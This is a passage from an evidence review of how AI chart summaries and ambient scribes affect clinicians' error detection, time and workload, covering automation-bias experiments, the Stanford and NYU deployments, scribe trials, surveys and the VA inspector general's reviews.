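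Links in a chart summary may work better than this. A physician who follows a link from "moderate aortic stenosis" to the cardiologist's note and reads "severe" can see the contradiction without any medical reasoning, while deciding whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis is much harder. But links don't protect against outdated facts. If a summary lists a drug that the patient has since stopped taking, the link leads to an old note that supports it, and the reader may feel surer of the mistake after checking. Some of Scout's errors at Duke were of this type.

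The physicians in this study also had an advantage over readers of summaries, because they had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Someone who reads a chart summary first has not yet formed their own view of the patient.

### Mammograms and missing prompts

Researchers had seen the same effect with images before they studied it with language models. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez reviews, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

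| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still in fewer than half of the cases. The radiologists could see the image throughout, so they always had the information they needed to reject a wrong suggestion. The results for the inexperienced group may be the most relevant to hospitals, since junior doctors do much of the chart reading.

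Like the trial in Pakistan, this experiment compared good suggestions with bad ones. It had no condition without suggestions. In a newer study, also in Sánchez's review, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service while they interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. In the examinations where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

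The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, the result agrees with Skitka's flight experiment and Lyell's prescribing study. In all three, people who could see the evidence overlooked it more often when they had a machine that was supposed to point it out and didn't. An omission from a summary is a similar failure, except that the evidence is usually less accessible to the reader.

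### How well the results apply to summaries

None of these experiments used a chart summary. Most gave people advice or a draft, and a wrong diagnosis is a different kind of error from an omission in a summary. A physician can correct a false statement in a summary by looking it up, but to reject a machine's diagnosis they have to trust their own judgment over the machine's. Summaries should therefore be safer than advice for readers who check them. The comparison is less favourable for readers who don't, because participants in these experiments missed errors even with the patient's message, the case description or the image in front of them, while a physician with a summary has to go and find the evidence.

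Critics can also object that the planted errors were far too common. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of their test suggestions, and Qazi and colleagues in half of the advice for one group. This inflates the number of errors that get through. If readers miss two-thirds of the errors, 22 faulty drafts in 100 lead to about 15 bad replies, while two faulty drafts in 100 lead to one or two.

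A high rate of planted errors probably does not inflate the chance of missing any single one. People who meet many errors have more reason to become suspicious, and complacency should grow as errors become rarer, so miss rates at work could be higher than in these experiments. The objection that planted errors are unrealistically frequent is also weaker for omissions, because the physicians in the *OmitEHR* audit found clinically meaningful ones in nearly every summary, though most were presumably less dangerous than a missed case of ketoacidosis.

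The participants knew that a mistake would not harm a real patient, which may have made them less careful than usual. But they also worked without interruptions from phone calls or other patients, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

The lack of a comparison without AI is a more serious weakness, because people also make mistakes on their own and follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Without an AI summary, a physician may get a hurried handover from a colleague, and will probably miss what the colleague forgot to mention.

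| Experiment | People | What they received | Same task without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 | Draft replies | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 | Diagnostic advice | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | Answers with sources | Yes, but always before seeing the AI's answer |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | Ratings of mammograms | No |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | Marks on mammograms | Yes |

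As the last two columns show, the experiments with text either have no comparison without AI or always put that comparison first, and the only experiment with a proper comparison used images. It is therefore well established that professionals often accept faulty AI output, even when they have the means to reject it, but much less certain how many more details they miss because of AI text.

### The experiment that is missing

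No published experiment appears to have removed a known fact from a chart summary and then measured what clinicians decided, which would be the most direct test of whether summaries hide important details. The closest studies each did only part of this. Bedi and colleagues measured how many omissions clinicians found, but not how they would have treated the patient. Lyell and colleagues measured prescribing choices, but the missing item was an alert rather than a line of text.

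The third near miss is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which did remove facts from clinical notes but tested AI reviewers, not clinicians. The study used 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the rest. Depending on their setup, the reviewers scored the faulty note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact. Guessing would achieve 50%. The physicians in Biro's experiment showed no such gap, so the results for AI reviewers are a poor guide to what people would miss.

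A direct test would need three groups of clinicians to make the same decision about the same patient, for example whether to prescribe lisinopril to someone who once had facial swelling after taking it. All three groups could open the patient's record. The first would have no summary, the second would have a summary that mentions the swelling, and the third would have the same summary without that line. The share of each group that avoids the drug because of the swelling would give rough values for *u*, *r* and *k* in the invented calculation, and an audit of real summaries would supply *c*. Hospitals could then work out whether their own tool leads clinicians to miss more of these details or fewer.

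Removing every trace of a fact from a note is difficult. In the notes used for the AI reviewers, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because some of it remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A summary without the line about swelling might still say that the patient "cannot take ACE inhibitors", and an alert reader would infer the swelling from that.

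The experiment would also have to be larger than most so far. Suppose 40% of clinicians would catch the fact with only the record, about the rate at which the Oregon trainees found problems, and 25% would catch it with the faulty summary, the rate for ketoacidosis in Biro's experiment. If each clinician made one decision, researchers would need about 150 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

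## Hospital deployments: time, workload and reported harm

When a hospital puts a summary tool into daily use, researchers can study how clinicians use it on ordinary shifts through computer logs, questionnaires and error reports. But nobody plants errors in a working hospital, so researchers learn only about the errors that clinicians notice and report.

### The Stanford pilot

From 1 August to 11 October 2025, 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating inpatients) on a 24-bed unit in Redwood City, California, tried MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts hospital course summaries. Researchers at Stanford Medicine built it because nothing comparable existed when they started. Their conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, gives the main results.

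Every night at midnight, the software gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the doctors' signed notes from each patient's stay. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the model wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest note, then revised it by going through the notes in order. It also added citations so doctors could trace statements to their sources. The doctors received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. The tool wrote a new draft for each patient every night, for a total of 1,274 drafts across 384 discharges.

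The doctors used edited AI text in 219 of the final discharge summaries (57%). The tool then stayed in routine use for another six months. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that Stanford turned it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its medical record supplier.

### Errors and possible harm

The doctors filled in feedback forms for 100 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They also rated the harm that each draft could have done if nobody had edited it:

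| Doctor's rating of the unedited draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm, likely | 1 |
| Mild harm, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |

Stanford's news story counts 21 drafts with potential for mild harm instead of 11, but the ratings would then add up to 110.

The worst-rated draft correctly recorded that doctors had switched a patient from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor who read only the draft could have concluded that the original infection still needed treating. A link to the source would not have helped much, since the doctor would have found the same switch in the notes. Two independent reviewers later decided that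 the draft posed no risk.

In another case, AI drafts helped a doctor notice details she might have missed. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, told Stanford that the drafts were most useful for complicated patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. She said they pointed out things "that I wasn't fully aware of". One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but which the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. A hospitalist who meets a patient that late is in much the same position as the reader of a chart summary, because she didn't see most of what the notes describe.

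According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many omissions occurred because events happened after the midnight draft, laboratory or pathology results were not in the notes, or the model failed to identify details as important. A better model would help only with the last problem. To address the others, the hospital would have to give the model more recent or more varied data.

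The researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" and did not change immediate decisions about treatment. But the study counted only omissions that the doctors had noticed and reported, so it doesn't show how many they overlooked. There may have been many, since physicians in the *OmitEHR* audit agreed on clinically meaningful omissions in nearly all the summaries by the same model. Stanford's tool revised its drafts in several steps, so its summaries may have been better. But the *OmitEHR* physicians also had software to point out possible omissions, while the Stanford doctors had to notice them unaided during a working day.

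The feedback also came mostly from drafts that the doctors had chosen to use. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%), but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). If they ignored some drafts because the drafts were poor, the true error rates are higher than the reported ones. For example, if 19 of the 25 drafts with omissions were used and six were unused, a hypothetical split, the omission rates would be about 22% for used drafts and 50% for unused ones. Across all 384 discharges, about a third of the drafts would then have omissions instead of a quarter. But the doctors may have ignored drafts for other reasons, such as having already written their own summary.

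No doctor rated any draft as likely to cause severe harm. Even if the 100 drafts were a random sample, the true rate of such drafts could be as high as about 3%. The ratings are also the opinions of the doctors who wrote the final summaries. The pilot did not collect opinions from the doctors who receive the summaries after discharge, who are the most likely to be misled by an omission.

### Felt time and logged time

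The researchers compared the pilot with April to July 2025, but only seven of the doctors had enough earlier data. Five of them became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The overall difference could be due to chance. The time between the patient leaving and the doctor completing the summary stayed about the same for six of the seven doctors and increased by 4.3 days for the other.

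The doctors thought they had saved much more, over ten minutes per summary according to Stanford. TechTarget reports that nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes, which is longer than the whole task normally took before the pilot, when the median logged time was 10.7 minutes.

They may have been partly right, because the logs covered only time spent in the discharge summary itself. A doctor who no longer had to search old notes before starting to write could have saved time that the researchers did not count. But reading the emailed draft also took time, and that was probably missing from the logs too.

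Another explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, using 24 small tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. They asked 401 Americans to predict how long the tasks would take with and without AI. A sample of 836 then did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

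The predictions for working alone were accurate to within three seconds on average. With AI, the tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no time on the easy ones. Even so, people who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the time taken.

These tasks took less than five minutes each, and the participants were paid online volunteers. They also made their predictions in advance, whereas the Stanford doctors were looking back on finished work. The experiment suggests that AI summaries can save time, since summarising a long article was one of only three tasks that AI clearly made faster. But it also suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on users' estimates of how much time they save. Yu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers expected AI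 to speed them up but took 19% longer with it.

The Stanford doctors did report less burnout. Ten of them filled in a questionnaire before and after the pilot, and their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout is 1.33, according to epocrates. The scores rose for two of the ten.

Without a control group, the researchers could not tell how much of this was due to the tool. Work may have been lighter in late summer than in spring, or the doctors may have enjoyed testing something their colleagues had built. Their average task load score on the NASA-TLX fell only from 57.5 to 52.3, and three of the ten doctors' scores rose. With so few doctors, the drop in the average could easily be due to chance.

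### Chart summaries in outpatient clinics

At NYU Langone, Silberlust and colleagues studied Epic's chart summary, which helped doctors read, while the Stanford tool helped them write. They used logs from about 16,000 visits to 17 clinicians to compare the three months before the tool's introduction in November 2024 with the three months after.

| Clinicians | Review time per visit before | After |
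|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 3 min 22 s | 3 min 4 s |
| The 6 who had reviewed charts longest | 5 min 58 s | 5 min 9 s |
| The other 11 | 1 min 57 s | 1 min 56 s |

The overall saving of 18 seconds per visit could be due to chance. It would add up to six minutes a day for a clinician with 20 visits. The six slowest reviewers would save about 16 minutes a day, and their improvement was significantly larger than the others'.

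However, some of this improvement may be regression to the mean. A clinician who happens to have unusually complicated patients for three months will have a long average review time, and it will probably fall in the next three months with or without AI. A control group would have shown how much of the improvement was due to this effect. Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the clinicians were volunteers who had taken part in earlier digital projects.

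Six of the 17 clinicians spent longer on chart review after the summaries were introduced. They may have been checking the AI text, waiting for it to appear or looking for information it left out. The logs did not record how long the software took to write a summary, though users complained of slowness for about 10% of the summaries they rated. The logs may also have missed time spent reading without clicking.

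Of the 444 summaries the clinicians rated, they marked 86 (19.3%) as too short or missing important information, and 13 (2.9%) as containing inaccurate or made-up information. Kahl and colleagues found the same pattern in San Diego, and here too the true number of omissions could be higher.

In a survey after one month, 21 of the 22 participants rated the tool's safety as good or better, but only 13 rated its completeness that highly. At least eight clinicians therefore gave good ratings for safety but not for completeness. This makes sense for someone who also reads the notes, but five of the 22 sometimes skipped them. The survey did not measure cognitive load, but about 55% of the clinicians said the tool saved them time and 32% said it made them more efficient.

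### Trials of ambient scribes

There is much more evidence on ambient scribes. These studies do not test chart summaries, but some have the control groups that the Stanford and NYU studies lacked.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a two-month UCLA trial, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians with Nabla cut their writing time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group also became 18 seconds faster. In a study without a control group, like Stanford's, the full 41 seconds would have appeared to come from the scribe.

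Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5%, while DAX had no clear effect. Yet task load, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla relative to the control group (about 10 and 8 points on a 100-point scale). The reduction in task load with Nabla narrowly missed statistical significance.

The DAX result is some of the best evidence that AI can make work feel easier without making it faster. However, the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their ratings. They also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect on visits where they used one could be larger than these averages. The physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and UCLA Health says the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns.

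The other large randomised trial took place at UW Health in Wisconsin. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe how 66 clinicians received Abridge's scribe in three groups, which started six weeks apart in random order. Until the last group started, the researchers could compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it.

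*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) reports a 0.44-point fall in work exhaustion as its main result (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). The slides by Afshar and Baumann show that the share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points (*p* = 0.04). This was not statistically significant because the researchers had split the usual 5% risk of a false positive between the two outcomes.

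Clinicians with the scribe also spent about 20 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour day. At first, they seemed to work less outside working hours, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of the measurements, some of which came from how they had processed the logs. Logged time can therefore be misleading too, even though it does not depend on how people feel about a tool.

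A third study, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, had a comparison group but was not randomised. Median time spent on notes fell by half a minute per appointment for scribe users and by 0.2 minutes for the comparison group.

### Scribes in emergency departments

The emergency physician with the breathless patient works under different conditions from the outpatient doctors in these trials. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied the introduction of Abridge's scribe in 14 emergency departments in one Virginia health system. Like the tools in the earlier trials, it is a scribe and not a chart summarizer.

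Kashiouris and colleagues report a drop in task load from 72.1 to 31.9 out of 100, four times as large as the effect of DAX at UCLA. But of 329 clinicians, only 25 answered the questionnaire before the scribe was introduced and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 in the second group used the scribe, so the second survey included no clinicians who had tried it and given up, or had never wanted it. Kashiouris and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than definitive.

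The researchers used logs to compare AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 clinicians and found no difference in editing time. The median was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 for the others, even though clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note. Timing started only once a first draft existed, so it excluded the time clinicians spent typing or dictating their own first drafts, which the AI scribe may have saved.

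Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that AI may move mental work from writing to checking instead of removing it. They did not measure whether the clinicians found the errors in the drafts, so their study can't show what the clinicians' editing achieved.

Other emergency departments have had conflicting results. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of scribe studies, includes one in which clinicians with a scribe spent 28% less time on documentation during their shifts. In another, physicians using an AI scribe spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The results conflict partly because the second study compared AI with human scribes, who had already taken over much of the typing.

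### Pooled evidence on workload

Gong and colleagues searched for every study that had measured clinicians' workload or burnout with a validated questionnaire while they used AI. They found 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen studies tested AI scribes, none tested chart summaries, and the rest tested imaging tools, decision support, drafts of messages to patients and an app to help nurses with burnout.

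Gong and colleagues could combine only two scribe studies for the task load index, and neither had a control group. The studies used different scales, so the results are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person.

| Scale | Average reduction with scribes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.29 | 0.42 to 2.16 |
| Time pressure | 1.46 | 0.11 to 2.81 |
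| Mental demand | 1.29 | −1.07 to 3.64 |

A negative reduction is an increase, so the studies do not rule out that scribes make the work more mentally demanding. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for effort, low for time pressure and very low for mental demand.

They also found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with scribes. With only three studies, the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new hospital would probably lie, was bound to be wide. It ran from a 94% reduction in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase.

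In their review, Gong and colleagues write that scribes reduced task load by 24 to 40 points, well above the ten points they consider meaningful, but the 40 needs correcting. It appears to come from the UCLA trial, which used a scale that went up to 400, so the reduction was about ten points out of 100. That trial, the largest randomised one in the review, therefore found an effect just large enough to matter. The 24 comes from a study without a control group. A smaller randomised trial, a two-week crossover with 40 clinicians, found a much larger drop in task load scores, from 221 to 118.

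*Beyond Time Saved* cites another meta-analysis, which combined 14 scribe studies and found that documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations. The interval was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.93, but most of the studies were low quality and their results varied widely. Adding more studies without control groups makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias they share.

Tools that interpret data for clinicians had mixed effects on workload. An AI tool that marked suspicious areas on prostate scans did not change radiologists' task load, but their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. An alert system for sepsis in children raised clinicians' task load from 43 to 57. A decision aid for emergency blood transfusions lowered task load from 64.5 with paper to 57.1. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on all such tools as very low.

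Imaging and alert tools may increase workload because clinicians have to check each result against the patient or the image. But no study measured the work of checking with a validated instrument, so the evidence can show that total workload rose or fell, but not whether checking was the reason. A low reported workload could also mean either that clinicians had little to check or that they had stopped checking.

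### Why writing tools are weak evidence about reading tools

Chart summaries may not reduce workload as scribes do, because the two tools replace different work. They are easy to group together because both produce a short text from a long source and hospitals often buy them from the same companies.

A doctor who uses an AI scribe has just spoken to the patient, so the scribe saves typing with little loss of information. If the draft leaves out an allergy, the doctor has a fair chance of remembering that the patient mentioned it. But writing a note can help a doctor think, and some of that benefit may be lost.

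A chart summary saves time that the physician would have spent learning about the patient. The physician with 359 notes can't check the summary against her memory. If she reads for two minutes instead of six, her workload will probably be lower, but she saves the time by leaving notes unopened. Any benefit depends on whether those notes contained something she needed, which a scribe study that finds lower task load doesn't measure.

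A scribe's note is also easier to check than a chart summary. A doctor can reread the note while the conversation is still fresh, but checking a chart summary for omissions means reading the record. Chart summaries therefore save the most effort for users who check them least, while a scribe can save effort even for careful users.

The hospital course summary lies between the two, because the Stanford doctors usually knew the patient but sometimes, like Liang, had only just met them. The average over all 384 discharges doesn't show whether doctors reported fewer omissions for patients they hardly knew, which would suggest that they were failing to notice some.

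### Less effort instead of less time

The Stanford researchers concluded that "the primary benefit of generative AI tools lies in cognitive offloading" rather than in saving time. In their view, correcting a draft is easier than starting from an empty page, even if it takes as long.

The claim is plausible for writing. The UCLA physicians with DAX reported lower task load without a clear saving of time, and some of the Wisconsin clinicians described lower cognitive load in interviews. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on simple tasks. The Stanford pilot supports the claim less well than its conclusion suggests, because it measured cognitive load directly and found no significant change. The researchers inferred the offloading mainly from lower burnout and from what the doctors told them. With only ten doctors, they could easily have missed a real reduction.

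For reading, AI summaries may save time as well as effort. Scout lowered both time and task load in the Duke trial, although the participants had a list of what to look for. At NYU, the slowest reviewers may have saved almost a minute per visit, but nobody measured their effort.

The benefit may be mostly reduced effort, and the Stanford researchers warn that it could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients. A study at five American hospitals gives some idea of how much patient numbers have risen, though it covered AI scribes rather than chart summaries. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, clinicians with scribes spent 13 fewer minutes per day in the record and saw half a patient more per week. Healthcare Dive puts the increase in visits at 1.7%, worth $167 a month per clinician.

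If a clinician works five days a week and a visit takes 30 minutes, the extra visits in that study would take up 15 of the 65 minutes saved each week, or about a quarter. The clinicians may have chosen to see the additional patients, and the figures don't show whether their hospitals had raised any targets.

The larger danger is that managers will plan around the time doctors feel they have saved. The Stanford unit discharged about five patients a day. If the tool saved ten minutes per summary, it would free about 50 minutes a day across the unit, enough for some extra patients. According to the logs, it freed at most 15 minutes a day. If managers added those patients, doctors would have to find the remaining time elsewhere, most easily by checking the drafts less carefully.

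## Interviews, surveys and official reviews

A computer log records how long a doctor had an AI draft open, but not what the doctor was looking for. Interviews and surveys can show which parts of a text people check, how far they trust it and what they think is missing. Official reviews can show whether a large organisation keeps track of errors. But we can't use these sources to measure how often readers miss details, because a doctor who has missed a drug reaction doesn't know it and so can't report it.

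### What doctors check and what they find missing

In two recent studies, researchers interviewed doctors about ambient scribes, not chart summaries. For *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), researchers observed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch general practitioners, first without a scribe and then with one, and interviewed all 12.

Most of the doctors said that the AI notes were not always accurate and that they had to review and adjust nearly every one. Several said that essential information or risk factors were occasionally missing. One kept taking his own notes because he could not rely on the AI scribe. He could check the AI text against them, which is one of the few ways to catch an omission, but writing them reduced the effort the scribe saved him.

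Almost all the doctors said the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, so they typed that part themselves. The scribe worked from sound, and doctors don't describe aloud everything they see and feel. The notes also tended to be worse for follow-up visits, phone calls, patients with several complaints and patients who switched between languages.

In the finished notes, treatment plans were 57% longer with the scribe, but there were about 20% fewer examination findings and measurements, such as pulse or temperature (95% confidence interval 8% to 31%). The doctors knew about this gap and said they filled it by hand, yet findings were still missing. Van Linschoten and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have put less effort into this part because the scribe had already written the rest. They conclude that a doctor's editing is not necessarily an adequate safeguard.

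In this rare case, researchers could compare what doctors said about their checking with the result. The comparison is rough because one researcher did the counting and nobody compared the notes with a reference standard. The doctors may also have examined patients less often in the second period, when they saw a slightly different mix of complaints.

Some of the doctors found that correcting a note took less mental effort than typing one. But one said that summarising was part of how they reasoned about a patient, and that the AI scribe could take this away. Another had become less inclined to make small talk because it made the summaries less accurate. Doctors could miss information that way too, since patients sometimes mention a symptom in passing.

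In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues, 2026), ten first-year doctors in Ireland tried an AI scribe on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. One said it was "not at the level that you could trust it solely". The doctors had seen small errors, such as "axial dressing" for Aquacel dressing, and one listed drug names, doses and follow-up times as things to check before approving a note.

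All of these are statements on the page, so a doctor can check them one by one. Some of the junior doctors expected the scribe to leave out less than they did. One said that a doctor writing the note might record a patient's early warning score but forget to record how well the patient could move, while the scribe "documents everything". Another pointed out that doctors don't say everything aloud on a ward round, so they would have to change their habits for the scribe to work.

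One participant suggested that a single junior doctor could check and print the AI scribe's notes for the whole round while the others dealt with urgent jobs. This would save time, but a doctor who had missed some of the bedside conversations would find the notes on those patients as hard to check as a chart summary. The doctors had used the scribe only in a simulation, so their answers describe what they would intend to do on a real ward.

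### Lost order and interpretation

A summary can contain all the relevant facts and still lose the connections between them. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 American physicians and interviewed four about how they reason and use AI. The physicians described following a patient over many visits, watching for trends in test results, noticing when a treatment did not have its usual effect and reconsidering old findings in light of new ones.

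Several people said that AI text captures conclusions better than the reasoning behind them. A cardiology fellow worried that AI notes could obscure the order of events and read so coherently that they hide questions the doctors have not resolved.

Suppose the breathless woman's doctors have raised her dose of water tablets three times since spring. She has become more breathless each time, and her cardiologist has begun to doubt that her heart is the cause. A summary might read "heart failure, on water tablets, dose recently increased". This is accurate, and an auditor who counted diagnoses and drugs might find nothing missing, but a physician who read only the summary might raise the dose again.

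Yi and colleagues state in their abstract that AI-generated text often omits the order of events and the interpretation that doctors rely on. Their evidence that this happens often is weaker than the abstract suggests, because they collected opinions and did not examine any AI text. Of the 39 physicians, 23 never or rarely used AI-generated notes. Those who did use them rated information loss at 2.46 out of 5 on average and distortion of their reasoning at 2.58, both slightly below the middle of the scale. The stronger complaints come from the interviews and written comments. The NYU audit gives more direct evidence, since the AI there often got the order of events wrong when it summarised its own summaries.

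Some details are already missing from the notes that the AI summarizes. The physicians said their own notes also tend to record conclusions and leave out doubts and alternatives. An AI summary can't include a doubt that the cardiologist never wrote down. A physician who read all the notes wouldn't find it either, but might guess it from the three changes of dose.

The physicians wanted features such as summaries across visits and reminders of unresolved questions. They rated the importance of AI that could follow a patient over time at 3.83 out of 5.

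### Confidence and checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, which covers office work in general. The 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, described 936 occasions on which they had used it to write, look things up, summarise or get advice. They said they had thought critically on 555 of these occasions (59%), and by this they mostly meant making sure that the result was good enough.

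For each occasion, participants rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if someone with a confidence of three had a 75% chance of reporting it, the same person would have a 60% chance at four and a 43% chance at five. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds of reporting critical thinking.

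General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task. So a doctor who is wary of AI could still stop checking a summary tool that has always seemed reliable.

The participants also described a shift in effort from gathering information to checking it. Of the 319 participants, 111 said that AI made information easier to find, while 56 said that finding it took more effort because they had to verify answers that could be wrong. Overall, the checking did not seem to cancel out the effort saved. Even for evaluating the quality of work, participants reported less effort with AI in 55% of the cases where they considered the question relevant.

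To check the output, 114 participants compared it with other sources, but only 23 described looking up the sources the AI had cited. One participant who had asked for a summary checked it for omissions, making sure it was "properly taking all info into account". Another did not think critically about a summary of meeting minutes because the task seemed trivial.

Participants also explained what kept them from thinking critically. They most often cited trust in the AI (83 people), followed by trouble improving a poor answer (72), trouble judging the answer (58), the task being trivial (55) and lack of time (44). An emergency physician is short of time and may find a summary hard to judge because she doesn't know the patient.

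### Why the survey cannot settle cause

Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Confidence in AI may make people careless, which would fit the research on automation complacency, but other explanations fit the same numbers.

The effect could also run in the opposite direction, because people who never check the output find no mistakes in it and so stay confident. Task difficulty could also explain both answers, since people have good reason to trust AI with an easy task and little reason to think hard about it. The researchers adjusted for the type of task (creating something, finding information or getting advice) but not for its difficulty.

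Another problem is that the same people rated both confidence and critical thinking. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, particularly when satisfied with the AI's answer. Someone pleased with the result might therefore report high confidence and little critical thinking even after checking it properly.

To find out whether confidence reduces checking, researchers would have to vary people's confidence at random. They could show half of a group of doctors a series of flawless summaries and the other half a series with obvious mistakes, then give everyone the same summary with an important fact missing. If the first half missed the fact more often, confidence would be the likely cause. The mammogram experiment did not test this, because all the radiologists first saw the same ten correct suggestions.

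People's impressions of an AI tool can be misleading. In a randomised experiment reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers wrote short documents with AI. Some used a version that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft. They wrote better documents than the others, but rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding. An employer who chose between the two versions based on users' helpfulness ratings would probably have picked the worse one.

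### The Veterans Affairs reviews

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for military veterans. In October 2025, its independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began reviewing how VA clinicians use AI chat tools.

VA staff could use two such tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department had built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Neither was designed for clinical work, but a clinician can give either one clinical information and a prompt, then copy the output into the patient's record.

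The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) published its memorandum *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) before finishing the review because it considered the first results urgent. Inspectors warned that AI can produce inaccurate output, "including omissions", which may affect diagnosis and treatment. They learned from interviews that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials in charge of AI had introduced chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety.

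The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, followed in June 2026. The inspectors could not measure how much clinicians used the tools, so they looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another in an app. They classed 79 of these as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. Staff who share prompts are probably keener on AI than most, so these numbers show what kinds of work clinicians give the tools, but not how often.

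The department did not review or test the shared prompts. This matters because Asgari and colleagues found that changing the instructions could more than halve the number of major omissions in AI notes. The VA OIG cites that study's error rates, but they come from consultation notes written with a different system. Nobody knows the rates for the VA's own chat tools.

The VA had already classed its ambient scribe as "high-impact" under federal policy, which required testing it before use, monitoring its performance and training its users. It did not class the chat tools this way, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for tasks similar to the scribe's. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text.

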